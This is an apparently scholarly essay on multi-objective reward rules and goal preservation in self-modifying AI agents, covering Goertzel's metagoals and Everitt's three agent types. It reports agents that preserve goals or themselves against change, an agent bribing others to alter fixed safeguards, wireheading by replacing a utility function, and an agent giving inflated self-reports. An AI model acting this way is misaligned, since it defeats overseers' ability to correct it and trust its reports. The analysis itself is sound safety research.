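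Hayes and colleagues state the general problem as an inequality. If $\mathbf{R}^-$ is what the agent has accrued, $\mathbf{R}^+$ is what it will receive from now on, and $u$ is a non-linear rule, then in general

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)\right] \ne u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\right].$$

The past no longer separates from the future, so the agent can't leave it out of the calculation.

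### Averaging the results or averaging the scores

When results vary, a designer also has to decide whether to apply the rule before or after taking the average. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, illustrate this with a commuter who rates journeys for speed and comfort and multiplies the two ratings. One day's journey rates (0, 2) and the next day's (2, 0). Each day's product is 0, so the average product is 0. But the average journey rates (1, 1), whose product is 1.

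Researchers can score each outcome and then average the scores, which gives the *expected scalarised returns*, or average the outcomes and then score the average, which gives the *scalarised expected returns*. The two are always equal when the score is a weighted sum.

Whether to average outcomes before scoring them or score each one first depends on what people care about. Hayes and colleagues describe an employee with flexible hours, who can make up for arriving late one day by arriving early on another. That employee cares about the average journey. But if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be scored separately. A patient who will have a treatment only once also has little use for its average result over many repetitions.

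The dispute about tossing a coin between A and C, no change and a full rewrite, turns on the same choice. Under the product rule, the scores are:

| Option | Average the results, then multiply | Multiply each result, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and C | 30.25 | 10 |
| B, limited rewrite | 25 | 25 |

The coin toss beats B only if the designer averages the outcomes before scoring them. That could suit a company that runs thousands of copies of the agent and cares about total output and the share of copies that keep their goal. For a single agent that will rewrite itself once, scoring each outcome separately makes more sense, and B then beats the coin toss. The lottery-based defence of weighted sums is therefore much weaker for one irreversible rewrite than for a choice repeated across many agents.

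### An agent that forgets its past results

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the product of its totals over two days. On the first day it receives (2, 0), and on the second it can choose (0, 2) or (1, 1).

| Choice on the second day | Product for that day alone | Totals for both days | Product of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 3 |

The agent should choose (0, 2). If it ignores what it received on the first day, it will choose (1, 1), because 1 × 1 is greater than 0 × 2.

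The agent may have accepted (2, 0) because it planned to balance it with (0, 2) on the second day. If it then applies the same product rule only to what lies ahead, it will abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened and its rule hasn't changed. An agent with a non-linear rule therefore needs to remember its past results to avoid undoing its own plans.

The best choice can also depend on the rewards an agent has already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent keeps two reward totals, wants the lower one to be as high as possible, and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should choose (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), since (4, 4) would leave its lower total at 4.

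The standard remedy is to add the running totals to the state, so that two agents in the same place with different totals are in different states. This restores the Bellman equation but greatly increases the number of states. If each of two totals can take 100 values, every original state becomes 10,000. A neural network can avoid listing them all by taking the accrued rewards as an extra input. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses this approach.

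An agent that can rewrite itself also has to preserve its record of past results. If a rewrite kept the product rule but erased the totals, the new version would depart from the old one's plan. Checking only that the rule is still there would not reveal the problem.

Memory can also help when the agent averages its results before scoring them. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) in which an agent stays in one state and repeatedly chooses among (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives a total of (10, 10). Alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives, but the agent has to remember which one it chose last. If it can randomise, it can choose between them by tossing a coin at every step, which gives an expected total of (15, 15) and needs no memory. Randomising can replace memory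 in this way only if the agent cares about averages.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers often test multi-objective learning on a simple game called Deep Sea Treasure, devised by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves up, down, left or right. Each move subtracts one point from the time score, and the game ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. Treasures further away are worth more. The shortest route to each of the ten treasures gives one point on the Pareto frontier.

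In the usual version, the frontier has a dent. A smaller game with invented numbers shows how this happens:

| Treasure | Moves needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 20 |
| Far | 19 | 100 |

Moving from the near treasure to the middle one gains about 2 points of value per extra move, while moving from the middle one to the far one gains about 9. Maximizing a linearly weighted sum therefore selects the near treasure or the far one but never the middle one, for the same reason that it never selects B in the paper clip table.

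The full game has eight treasures between the two ends. In tests in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), one existing method found only the two ends, while the new method recovered all ten points. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* used the Chebyshev rule and the record of accrued rewards to look for the points in the dent. The record is needed as well as the curved rule because, as *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) points out, applying a non-linear rule to the current state alone does not maximise the score for the whole game.

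A more recent comparison shows that a summary statistic can easily hide the missing treasures. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents on the dented version with 11 evenly spaced sets of weights, using either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev rule. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once instead of reducing them to one number. Each run lasted 400,000 steps, and they averaged the results over ten trials. All the methods reached a similar *hypervolume*, the area that the discovered points dominate above a chosen reference point, although Pareto Q-learning reached it faster.

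Methods with similar hypervolume may have found different treasures. In the three-treasure game, with Shah and Jeewa's reference point of no treasure and 50 moves, the near and far treasures give a hypervolume of 3,118. Adding the middle one raises it by about 5%, to 3,289. The far treasure accounts for nearly all of the area, so a method could miss every compromise and still score well. Shah and Jeewa conclude that the weighted rules favour certain parts of the frontier and that weights covering all of it are hard to find.

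The dent comes from the values the designers gave the treasures. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, note that these values vary between publications and that one set removes the dent. With such values, linear weights can in principle find every treasure, according to *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), though the distant ones remain hard to reach by trial and error. The game shows that the failure can happen, but not how often real problems have dents. It is also tiny and involves no chance. Cassimon and colleagues count 60 squares the submarine can reach and 240 combinations of square and move. They propose a version with up to 355,740 combinations, which adds momentum and a third objective, fuel.

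### Whether one reward is enough

The difficulties with non-linear rules bear on a larger dispute about what a single reward can represent. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote claims by Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases, and thought a solution to the general problem would also cover those cases.

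Vamplew and colleagues reply that the relationship is the other way round. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for single rewards, while the reverse is not true. They also point out that weighted combinations miss any compromise in a dent, and that a single number cannot represent strict priority. (This last point applies when scores can vary continuously, but not to a finite list of options.)

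Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives its rewards separately can learn about objectives that don't matter to it yet, and adapt quickly if priorities change. An agent that receives only the combined reward has no information about how its actions would score under different priorities. Animals also seem to have separate drives. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals pursue food, water, company and sex as separate aims, even if evolution selects for reproductive success alone.

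They also think that using a single reward is dangerous for very capable systems because it makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely. Hayes and colleagues give a more modest, practical reason for keeping objectives separate. If a robot with a single reward breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected total reward by 3.451. A robot with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting a dog by 0.5 percentage points. Someone could then check whether the robot had misjudged the risk or given the dog's safety too much weight.

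Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums of the rewards at each step, but this doesn't settle whether a single reward could be enough, because a reward need not be a weighted sum. A designer could give no reward until the end and then give a reward equal to the product of the two totals. An agent that remembered its totals and maximised this reward would follow the product rule exactly. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the past a reward may take into account.

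### When a reward for the current step suffices

Skalse and Abate study whether a single reward can replace several when every reward depends only on the current state and action. They consider rules that rank all possible policies by their average total on each original reward, and they keep the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting probabilities and discount factor the same. They prove that a single reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards. No single reward can reproduce the rankings given by strict priority, maximin, minimums or counting how many targets a policy meets, except in trivial cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

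Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles Harsanyi's, but its premises cover only the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about through its policy, rather than every possible lottery.

The requirement to match the whole ranking is crucial. If a designer only wants the right policy to come first, a reward can achieve that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. For example, a reward of 1 for choosing B, the limited rewrite, and 0 for anything else puts B first. But that reward does not reproduce the product rule's full ranking. If the designer averages the scores before multiplying them, a coin toss between A and C scores 30.25, while A and C each score 10. No reward for the individual choices can rank the coin toss above both A and C, because its expected reward is always the average of their rewards.

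Skalse and Abate insist that a reward capture the whole ranking of policies because learning agents rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones. This is a good argument for large problems. In a small problem, a designer who already knows that B is the right choice can reward B directly, though the agent would then have little left to work out.

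They also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward for the current state and action can make an agent's total equal the logarithm of another reward's total in every possible course of events. Taking the logarithm of each step's reward doesn't work. For example, ten steps with a reward of 1 have logarithms that add up to 0, but the logarithm of their total is 1 (to base 10, without discounting). Logarithms made B the best choice in the one-off table, but using them over a series of decisions means the agent needs memory again.

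This result covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. If each state in an environment can be reached by only one route, the current state is enough to work out the past, so a reward can mimic a curve. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution because someone would have to know the environment in detail and design a new reward for each new environment.

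### The conditions behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of a list of rewards. The hypothesis, due to Sutton, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite record of what an agent observed and did. They prove that a reward for each step, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

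1. **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** the preferences never go round in a circle.
3. **Independence:** as in Harsanyi's theorem, mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. **Temporal indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number from 0 to 1.

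The first four are the usual conditions of expected-utility theory. They already guarantee a single reward of a kind, since each step can earn whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. Such a reward may depend on the entire past, however, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The fifth condition removes this dependence. It implies that the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

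$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which has the same form as the Bellman equation.

In the two-day example, the product rule fails the fifth condition. By themselves, (1, 1) has a utility of 1 and (0, 2) has a utility of 0. After (2, 0), they lead to utilities of 3 and 4. Adding the same first step has reversed the preference, which no discount between 0 and 1 can do. A reward that depends on the past can represent the rule by assigning 3 to (1, 1) and 4 to (0, 2) after a first day of (2, 0), but 1 and 0 if they come first. In this case the agent needs only the two totals, not the whole history.

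Other ways of handling the two aims break different conditions:

| Approach | A condition it breaks | Example from the paper clip options |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some pairs unranked, as Eckersley proposes | Completeness | Neither A nor C is better, and they are not equally good |
| Strict priority for average retention | Continuity | A beats E, which makes no clips, and E beats C, but no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as E |
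| A minimum of 5 on average retention | Independence | A beats C, but an even mixture of C and A beats A |
| Product of the average scores | Independence | A and C are equally good, but an even mixture of them is better than either |
| Average product of the totals | Temporal indifference | Not visible in a single choice |

In the third row, C falls below the minimum, so A wins. An equal mix of A and C has an average retention of 5.5, which meets the minimum, and it beats A because its average output is 5.5 and A's is 1. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

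Skalse and Abate's theorem and Bowling and colleagues' theorem are compatible because they differ on whether the designer can add information to the state. Skalse and Abate do not let the designer add memory, which is why non-linear rules fail. Bowling and colleagues let the designer base rewards on information missing from the agent's own observations, and they note that enlarging the state in this way can repair a failure of the fifth condition. It does not repair a failure of the other four, because adding a running total to the state cannot make an incomplete ranking complete or turn a minimum on averages into an expected utility.

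A single reward can represent an agent's wish for both output and keeping its goal, even when one is worth little without the other, if the agent scores each outcome before averaging and the state records enough of the past. A single reward cannot express a strict minimum on the average chance of keeping the goal, however much the agent remembers. Bowling and colleagues treat all five conditions as requirements of rational goals, but someone who wants the minimum can reply that the conditions should be relaxed to allow it.

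## Goals that include their own preservation

In the paper clip table, someone outside the agent compares the chance of keeping the goal with the agent's output. A designer could instead make keeping the goal part of the goal itself, so that the agent would rate a rewrite lower if it was likely to remove the goal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has worked on versions of this idea since 2008. His later versions use a *metagoal*, a goal about how the agent's other goals may change.

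*On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) introduced a speculative paper on goal drift. The paper's abstract proposes representing self-referential goals with multi-objective optimisation and hypersets, which are sets that may contain themselves. It treats self-modification as a mapping that the agent applies repeatedly, turning each goal into the next, and suggests borrowing results about mappings with a random element. Goertzel thought that goals people care about might plausibly survive this process, but he left open how serious goal drift is in practice and warned that his equations were not proofs. One reader replied that trading off the original goal against any other would lower the expected achievement of the original.

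### Why a goal can refer to itself

Suppose $A$ is making paper clips and the agent's whole goal is

$$G = \{\text{achieve } A,\ \text{keep } G\}.$$

The second part protects the whole goal, including itself. If it protected only $A$ in the next version of the agent, a rewrite could keep $A$ but delete the instruction to protect it. The version after that could drop $A$ without breaking any rule.

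This definition looks circular because $G$ appears on both sides. Written out in full, it never ends: make clips, and keep the goal of making clips and keeping the goal of making clips, and so on. Some circular definitions are useless, such as $x = x + 1$, which no number satisfies, or $x = x$, which every number satisfies. Others have exactly one solution, such as $x = 1 + x/2$, which only 2 satisfies. Goertzel's example is an endless list of 1s. Adding a 1 to the front gives the same list, which is enough information to work out every entry.

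Standard set theory still excludes $G$, because its axiom of foundation does not allow a set to contain itself. Hyperset theory replaces this axiom with the Anti-Foundation Axiom. A set can be drawn as a point with arrows to its members, and under the new axiom every such diagram describes exactly one set, even if the arrows form a loop. The diagram for $G$ has one arrow from $G$ to $A$ and one from $G$ back to itself, so it is finite even though the written-out version is endless. Hyperset theory is consistent if standard set theory is.

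An agent could store such a goal as a short instruction that points to itself, much as a program can read its own source code, so it would not need to store anything infinite. In *Hyperset Models of Self, Will and Reflective Consciousness*, Goertzel (2011) argues more generally that hypersets can exist as patterns in finite computers.

The goal makes sense, but it does not specify how much weight $A$ gets relative to keeping $G$. If the agent adds its scores for the two parts with fixed weights, it will still never choose the limited rewrite B, because moving the trade-off inside the goal does not change the arithmetic.

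### An evaluator outside the agent

Goertzel's next proposal, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), kept part of the system fixed. It describes an agent with an external evaluator that rates how well each possible future meets the goal. Inside the agent, one program searches for better programs and another predicts what those programs would do. A hard-wired tester checks the predictions against past records. A fixed "metaprogram" then gives control of the agent to whichever program is predicted to do best by the evaluator's ratings. The goal includes preserving this arrangement. The name comes from a friend of Goertzel's, who said such an agent needed a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals.

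Goertzel conjectured that the agent would provably keep the arrangement while improving itself, as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He started a proof but published only the conjecture. Much of the difficulty is in ensuring that the evaluator works correctly. If the evaluator can also modify itself, it needs an evaluator of its own, and the chain of evaluators has to end with a person or something fixed. Goertzel thought it would be harder still to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes without losing the goal's "spirit".

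Goertzel (2014) argued informally in *GOLEM* that a design of this general kind, which could be wrapped around many different AI systems, might preserve its initial goals while becoming much more intelligent. By 2024, he no longer thought fixed parts would work for systems at or above human level. In his paper on metagoals from that year, he argues that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that a capable agent could persuade or bribe others to change the fixed parts.

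### Goals that create improved successors

In 2020, Goertzel considered goals that are supposed to change. The agent's initial goal is to achieve $A$, create an improved goal $G_1$, and fulfill $G_1$. The new goal must add something to the old one and be consistent with its spirit. Since $G_1$ also contains the instruction to create an improved goal, it leads to $G_2$, then $G_3$, and so on.

Each goal only has to fit the spirit of the one before, so small errors can accumulate. If every new goal kept 99% of the spirit of its predecessor and the losses multiplied, only about 37% would remain after 100 replacements. The original goal determines what counts as its spirit, so a vague goal allows many different successors.

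Goertzel asked whether the series might converge. Its limit would be a goal whose improved version is itself. An improvement has to add something, but adding to an infinite object can leave it unchanged, as when another one is added to the front of the endless list of ones. He sketched a way to measure the distance between hypersets by turning their diagrams into fractals, and thought it plausible that the series would approach its limit by this measure.

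He compared the series to the Koch snowflake, a shape made by starting with a triangle and repeatedly adding a smaller triangle to the middle of every side. The first few stages look quite different from one another, while the hundredth is almost the same as the ninety-ninth but still clearly different from the original triangle. The first step adds a third to the triangle's area, and each later step adds four ninths as much as the one before, so the area approaches 1.6 times the original. The three straight sides become an infinitely long, jagged edge.

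Goertzel's conclusion about goals is limited in the same way. An agent far along the series might be confident that its future goals will resemble its present one, but he saw no reason to think that an agent starting with roughly human goals would avoid radical drift before then. He called even the claim that goals eventually settle down highly tentative, because it depends on a sketch rather than a proof.

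### Limiting each change to a fraction of the last

The metagoal that Goertzel proposed in 2024 gives an explicit rule for settling down. The agent spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on the metagoal, which governs how it modifies itself. Time is divided into equal intervals, and some measure gives the distance between any two goals. If $d_n$ is the distance that the agent's goal moves during the $n$th interval, the metagoal requires

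$$d_{n+1} < c\,d_n,$$

where $c$ is a fixed number below 1. In other words, each change in the goal must be smaller than the last by at least the factor $c$.

To see how far the goal could move, let $\delta$ be the size of the first change. The second change must be less than $c\delta$, the third less than $c^2\delta$, and so on. The total drift after any number of changes is therefore less than

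$$\delta\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-c}.$$

Suppose the paper clip agent's goal can shift towards staples, on a scale from 0 (only clips matter) to 100 (only staples matter). It starts at 0, and the first change moves it to 8. If all later changes go in the same direction and are as large as the rule allows, the totals are approximately:

| Factor $c$ | Drift after 10 changes | Upper limit on total drift |
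|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.98 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 52.1 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 76.5 | 800 |

With $c = 0.5$, the agent ends up at nearly 16 and still cares mostly about clips. With $c = 0.9$, it settles at nearly 80 and cares mostly about staples. With $c = 0.99$, the limit is far beyond the end of the scale, and the agent could come to care only about staples after 14 changes. The rule stabilises the goal in all three cases, but the final goal can be far from the original.

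The fixed factor is essential because changes that keep getting smaller can still add up without limit. This happens when the $n$th change is $8/n$, which gives changes of 8, 4, 2.67, 2 and so on.

To keep the total drift below $D$, a designer has to limit the first change to $D(1-c)$. With $c = 0.9$ and a limit of 5 points, for example, the first change could be at most half a point. Goertzel's condition doesn't restrict the first change, and it gives an agent that wants room for later changes a reason to make a large one early. Also, if the goal doesn't change during some interval, the next change would have to be less than zero, which is impossible. Replacing "less than" with "at most" avoids the contradiction, but the goal could then never change again. A cap on the distance from the original goal would have neither problem.

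### What the contraction theorem would imply

Goertzel bases the metagoal on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. A contraction is a process that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor each time. Under the theorem's conditions, a contraction leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeating it from any other point leads toward that one. Goertzel describes the agent by a probability distribution over its possible states, including its goals, and argues that the metagoal would make the agent's development a contraction on average.

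This doesn't follow from the condition on successive changes. Two agents could both obey the metagoal with $c = 0.5$, one starting at 0 on the scale and the other at 50. If each first moves up by 8, they can settle near 16 and 66. Both have then become stable but are still 50 apart, whereas a contraction would have brought them together.

A real contraction would also be a strange way to preserve a goal, because it leads to the same distribution from any start. An agent that began by caring about clips and one that began by caring about staples would end up with the same probabilities of having each goal. The original goal would survive only if the process happened to favour it.

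Goertzel accepts that an agent's goal will never stop changing in a changing environment, because random disturbances keep altering it. He expects the changes to shrink to a small, steady size. He compares the agent to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with friction, that receives random kicks.

However, friction only slows the weight down. The spring pulls it back to the centre, and nothing in the metagoal's condition pulls the agent back to its original goal. Suppose disturbances keep each change at about one point, in a random direction. The goal will typically be about 10 points from where it started after 100 changes and about 30 points away after 1,000. The upper limit of $\delta/(1-c)$ no longer applies, because the changes have stopped shrinking. Smaller steps alone only slow the drift, whereas Goertzel says that the metagoal would prevent unlimited drift.

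### Goertzel's list of ways to fail

Goertzel lists seven reasons why the argument might fail for a real system:

1. The agent may put too little effort into the metagoal to counteract other influences on its goals.
2. The environment may push its goals apart faster than the metagoal can stabilise them.
3. Rare but extreme events may cause large changes, even if the goal usually settles.
4. The measure of distance may miss important differences between goals.
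5. The agent may develop in sudden jumps, which the mathematics does not allow for.
6. There may be several stable goals, or the agent may cycle between goals without settling on any.
7. As the agent learns and modifies itself, it may gradually work around the metagoal.

The fourth problem becomes more serious when the agent can revise its measure of distance, as Goertzel allows in a more flexible version of the proposal. The agent then uses its current measure to judge changes in its goal, its metagoal and the measure itself. If it came to regard staples as a kind of paper clip, it could move most of the way to staples and measure almost no change. Goertzel responds by assuming that the changes also shrink according to a fixed background measure that the agent does not use. He acknowledges that the argument could fail if revisions to the agent's own measure do not shrink quickly enough.

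An experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) loosely parallels the sixth problem. A Gemini model repeatedly rewrote itself and adopted a series of named personas, each of which criticised the last. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and does not grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because managing a garden seemed a burden. In one run, the Weaver appeared at levels 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener, or a close variant, at levels 5, 11, 15 and 20. These changes in how the model described itself may not have affected its goals, but they show that repeated self-revision can keep returning to old positions instead of settling.

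### Allowing the goal to change at a limited pace

Goertzel also proposes metagoals for agents whose goals should keep evolving. The simplest limit is a cap $k$ on the change in each interval:

$$d_n \le k.$$

A cap on how much the goals can change per interval limits the pace of change but not the total. With a cap of one point, the paper clip agent could, after 100 intervals, care only about staples.

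Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem to argue that such an agent would still settle into a steady pattern of behaviour. The theorem guarantees that a process has at least one fixed point if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output and it stays within a set that is convex and, roughly speaking, limited in extent. Unlike the contraction theorem, it allows several fixed points and gives no simple method for finding them. The agent would have to search for suitable rewrites, for example by simulating many possible versions of itself, which Goertzel expects to require a lot of computing power or advanced intelligence. He also argues that the need to search would give the agent a reason to remain simple enough to understand, because it couldn't search effectively among versions whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

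His preferred approach is a hybrid metagoal that depends on how well things are going:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Its goals are reasonably well satisfied, and it can control change reliably | Lets its goals evolve at a moderate pace |
| It lacks the resources or suitable conditions for this | Falls back on simpler methods, such as keeping its goals stable |
| Its goals remain badly unsatisfied | Leans towards changing them, even without the usual safeguards |
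| Neither approach seems compatible with its survival or growth | May set both aside and modify itself more freely |

Like the threshold rules for choosing a compromise, Goertzel's hybrid metagoal gives priority to different aims in different circumstances. But it protects the goal least when the goal is hardest to achieve. If the paper clip agent went without wire for a long time, it would have a reason to adopt an easier goal, whereas a designer might want it to keep looking for wire. The chess agent that replaced its utility function with a constant score of 1 is an extreme case of switching to an easier goal. Goertzel acknowledges that the hybrid metagoal does not guarantee predictable behaviour, but he sees it as a way to make stable or slowly changing goals more likely.

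### Goals that grow back after damage

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) extends the idea from changes an agent chooses to changes that happen to it, such as damage or forgetting. Goertzel distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if the agent contains a statement of it, such as a line in a prompt. It is *stable* if the agent's deliberate self-modifications are restricted so that they do not drift away from it. It is *possessed* if the agent's normal processes would rebuild it after someone deleted the statement, and the rebuilt goal would control the agent's behaviour as before.

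A person's honesty affects what they notice, what they remember and what feels difficult to do, and it does not depend on a single sentence in the brain. By contrast, Goertzel thinks that a typical language model would pursue the opposite of its current goal just as readily if someone changed the prompt.

His proposed test has four steps:

1. Copy the agent into a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm.
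2. Damage the copy by deleting the statement of the goal, erasing related memories, or cutting the links between the goal and the agent's actions.
3. Measure whether the goal returns to its former role, and how long this takes.
4. Repeat with different amounts of damage, and use the results to predict recovery from kinds of damage not yet tried.

Goertzel defines a goal's *regenerative depth* as the amount and kind of damage it can recover from. To track recovery, he imagines a measure that is zero when the goal is fully in control and rises as more of its supports go missing. For a possessed goal, the agent's ordinary activity brings the measure back down, and damage raises it only in proportion to how severe the damage is.

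This adds the pull back toward the original goals that the 2024 condition lacked. Goertzel describes the older metagoal as reducing the agent's distance from its intended goals, but the 2024 formula only makes each change smaller than the last. If the paper clip agent drifts 8 points from its original goal and then halves that distance at every step, the distance falls to 4, then 2, then 1. Under the 2024 formula with $c = 0.5$, the distance could instead grow from 8 to nearly 12, then nearly 14, and settle near 16.

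Repair also has to keep up with new changes. Suppose each round of rewriting and damage adds 4 points to the dial, and repair halves the reading between rounds. The reading after successive rounds is 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and it never reaches 8. If repair removes only 3 points between rounds, the reading rises by 1 point each round without limit, although no single round looks alarming. Goertzel therefore wants a gate that checks the agent's current condition before each self-modification. The gate might allow a rewrite when the goal is healthy but refuse the same rewrite when the agent is still recovering from the last one.

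An agent needs the gate to block any single rewrite that is too large for repair to handle, and it needs repair to counter the slow effects of forgetting or tampering. With both in place, the trade-off between performance and retention depends partly on timing. An agent that allows more time for repair can safely make larger rewrites, but it has to wait longer for the improvements. Repair also uses computing resources that could go towards the task. Goertzel recommends guaranteeing a minimum amount for repair, because an attacker could otherwise weaken a goal by cutting off those resources.

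### Evidence on recovery

Goertzel's post presents only theory and describes the experiments as still to come. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published results from the recovery test. Goertzel believes that agents built on OmegaClaw, which adds a symbolic long-term memory to a language model, can have goals, but the test has not yet confirmed this.

The most relevant experiment so far, in *Layered Mutability* (2026), restored an agent's original description of itself after a period of change, instead of deleting it. The agent's behaviour did not fully return to what it had been. This supports Goertzel's distinction between storing a goal and acting on it. It also suggests that new behaviour can become as persistent as the behaviour it replaced, so a goal that survives damage need not be the original one. The result is preliminary because the experiment used one family of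 models and a few hand-built tasks, and changed only text and memory.

An agent's own account of its recovery may also be unreliable. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent that checked seven of its beliefs about itself and found nothing wrong, although several were inflated. The errors emerged only after a colleague challenged the agent. The account gives the number he exposed as five in one place and two in another. This informal episode concerned honesty and did not test recovery, but it is a reason to measure what a damaged agent does instead of asking it whether its goal has returned.

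Readers of Goertzel's proposal raised two further objections. The first was that the dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether caused by damage or by a justified correction, so an agent might undo the correction. The second was that when an agent has several values, repairing one may weaken another, so deciding what to repair would itself be a multi-objective problem. If the agent had the resources to fully restore only one of two damaged values, it would need a way to choose among restoring the first, restoring the second, and partly restoring both.

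## Whether keeping the goal is a separate aim or only a means

Goertzel's metagoals give an agent an extra reason to keep its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom thought that most agents would have a reason anyway, because keeping a goal helps to achieve it. If that is an agent's only reason, the paper clip table doesn't need a separate column for goal retention.

### Keeping a goal because it serves the goal

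Suppose an agent that wants paper clips is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paper clips each would lead to, and the paper clip goal will usually win. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, explain this way why an agent would aim to keep its goals. Bostrom calls this aim "goal-content integrity" and expects it in agents with a wide range of final goals.

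Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives", meaning they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

He also thinks that keeping a goal is in one sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy continues to pursue the goal. The paper clip agent could therefore accept being deleted if its replacement were just as committed to making clips.

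Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- **Social signalling:** others may refuse to deal with an agent they don't trust, so it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check that it has done so.
- **Social preferences:** others may care what the agent's goals are, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
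- **Preferences about its own goals:** the agent may want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion, for example.
- **Storage costs:** part of a goal may take up more memory or processing than it is worth.

In the third case, the agent cares about what its goals are, not only about what they lead to. Goertzel's self-referential goals are of the same kind, except that the agent wants its goal to stay the same. Bostrom's account therefore allows keeping a goal to be a separate aim, but his general argument doesn't rely on this.

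The argument is also less straightforward for an agent with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. If an agent wants both clips and staples, and deleting the clip goal would free enough memory for it to make far more staples, the deletion may serve its present goals better overall.

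### Three agents that judge the future differently

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for the conditions under which it fails. They compare three agents that differ in how they evaluate a plan. Let $h_k$ be everything that has happened up to step $k$, leaving out any changes the agent has made to itself, and let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at the present step $t$. The values the agents assign to a plan are

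$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big],$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big],$$

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big].$$

"Same" means the agent predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. "Actual" means it predicts what it will do after any changes it makes to itself. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

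| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its behaviour? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | In favour |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Against harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent behaves like the chess program that replaced its utility function with one that always returns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10, the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this replacement at every step is always optimal for such an agent. They warn that the agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, although it might also be indifferent to being switched off.

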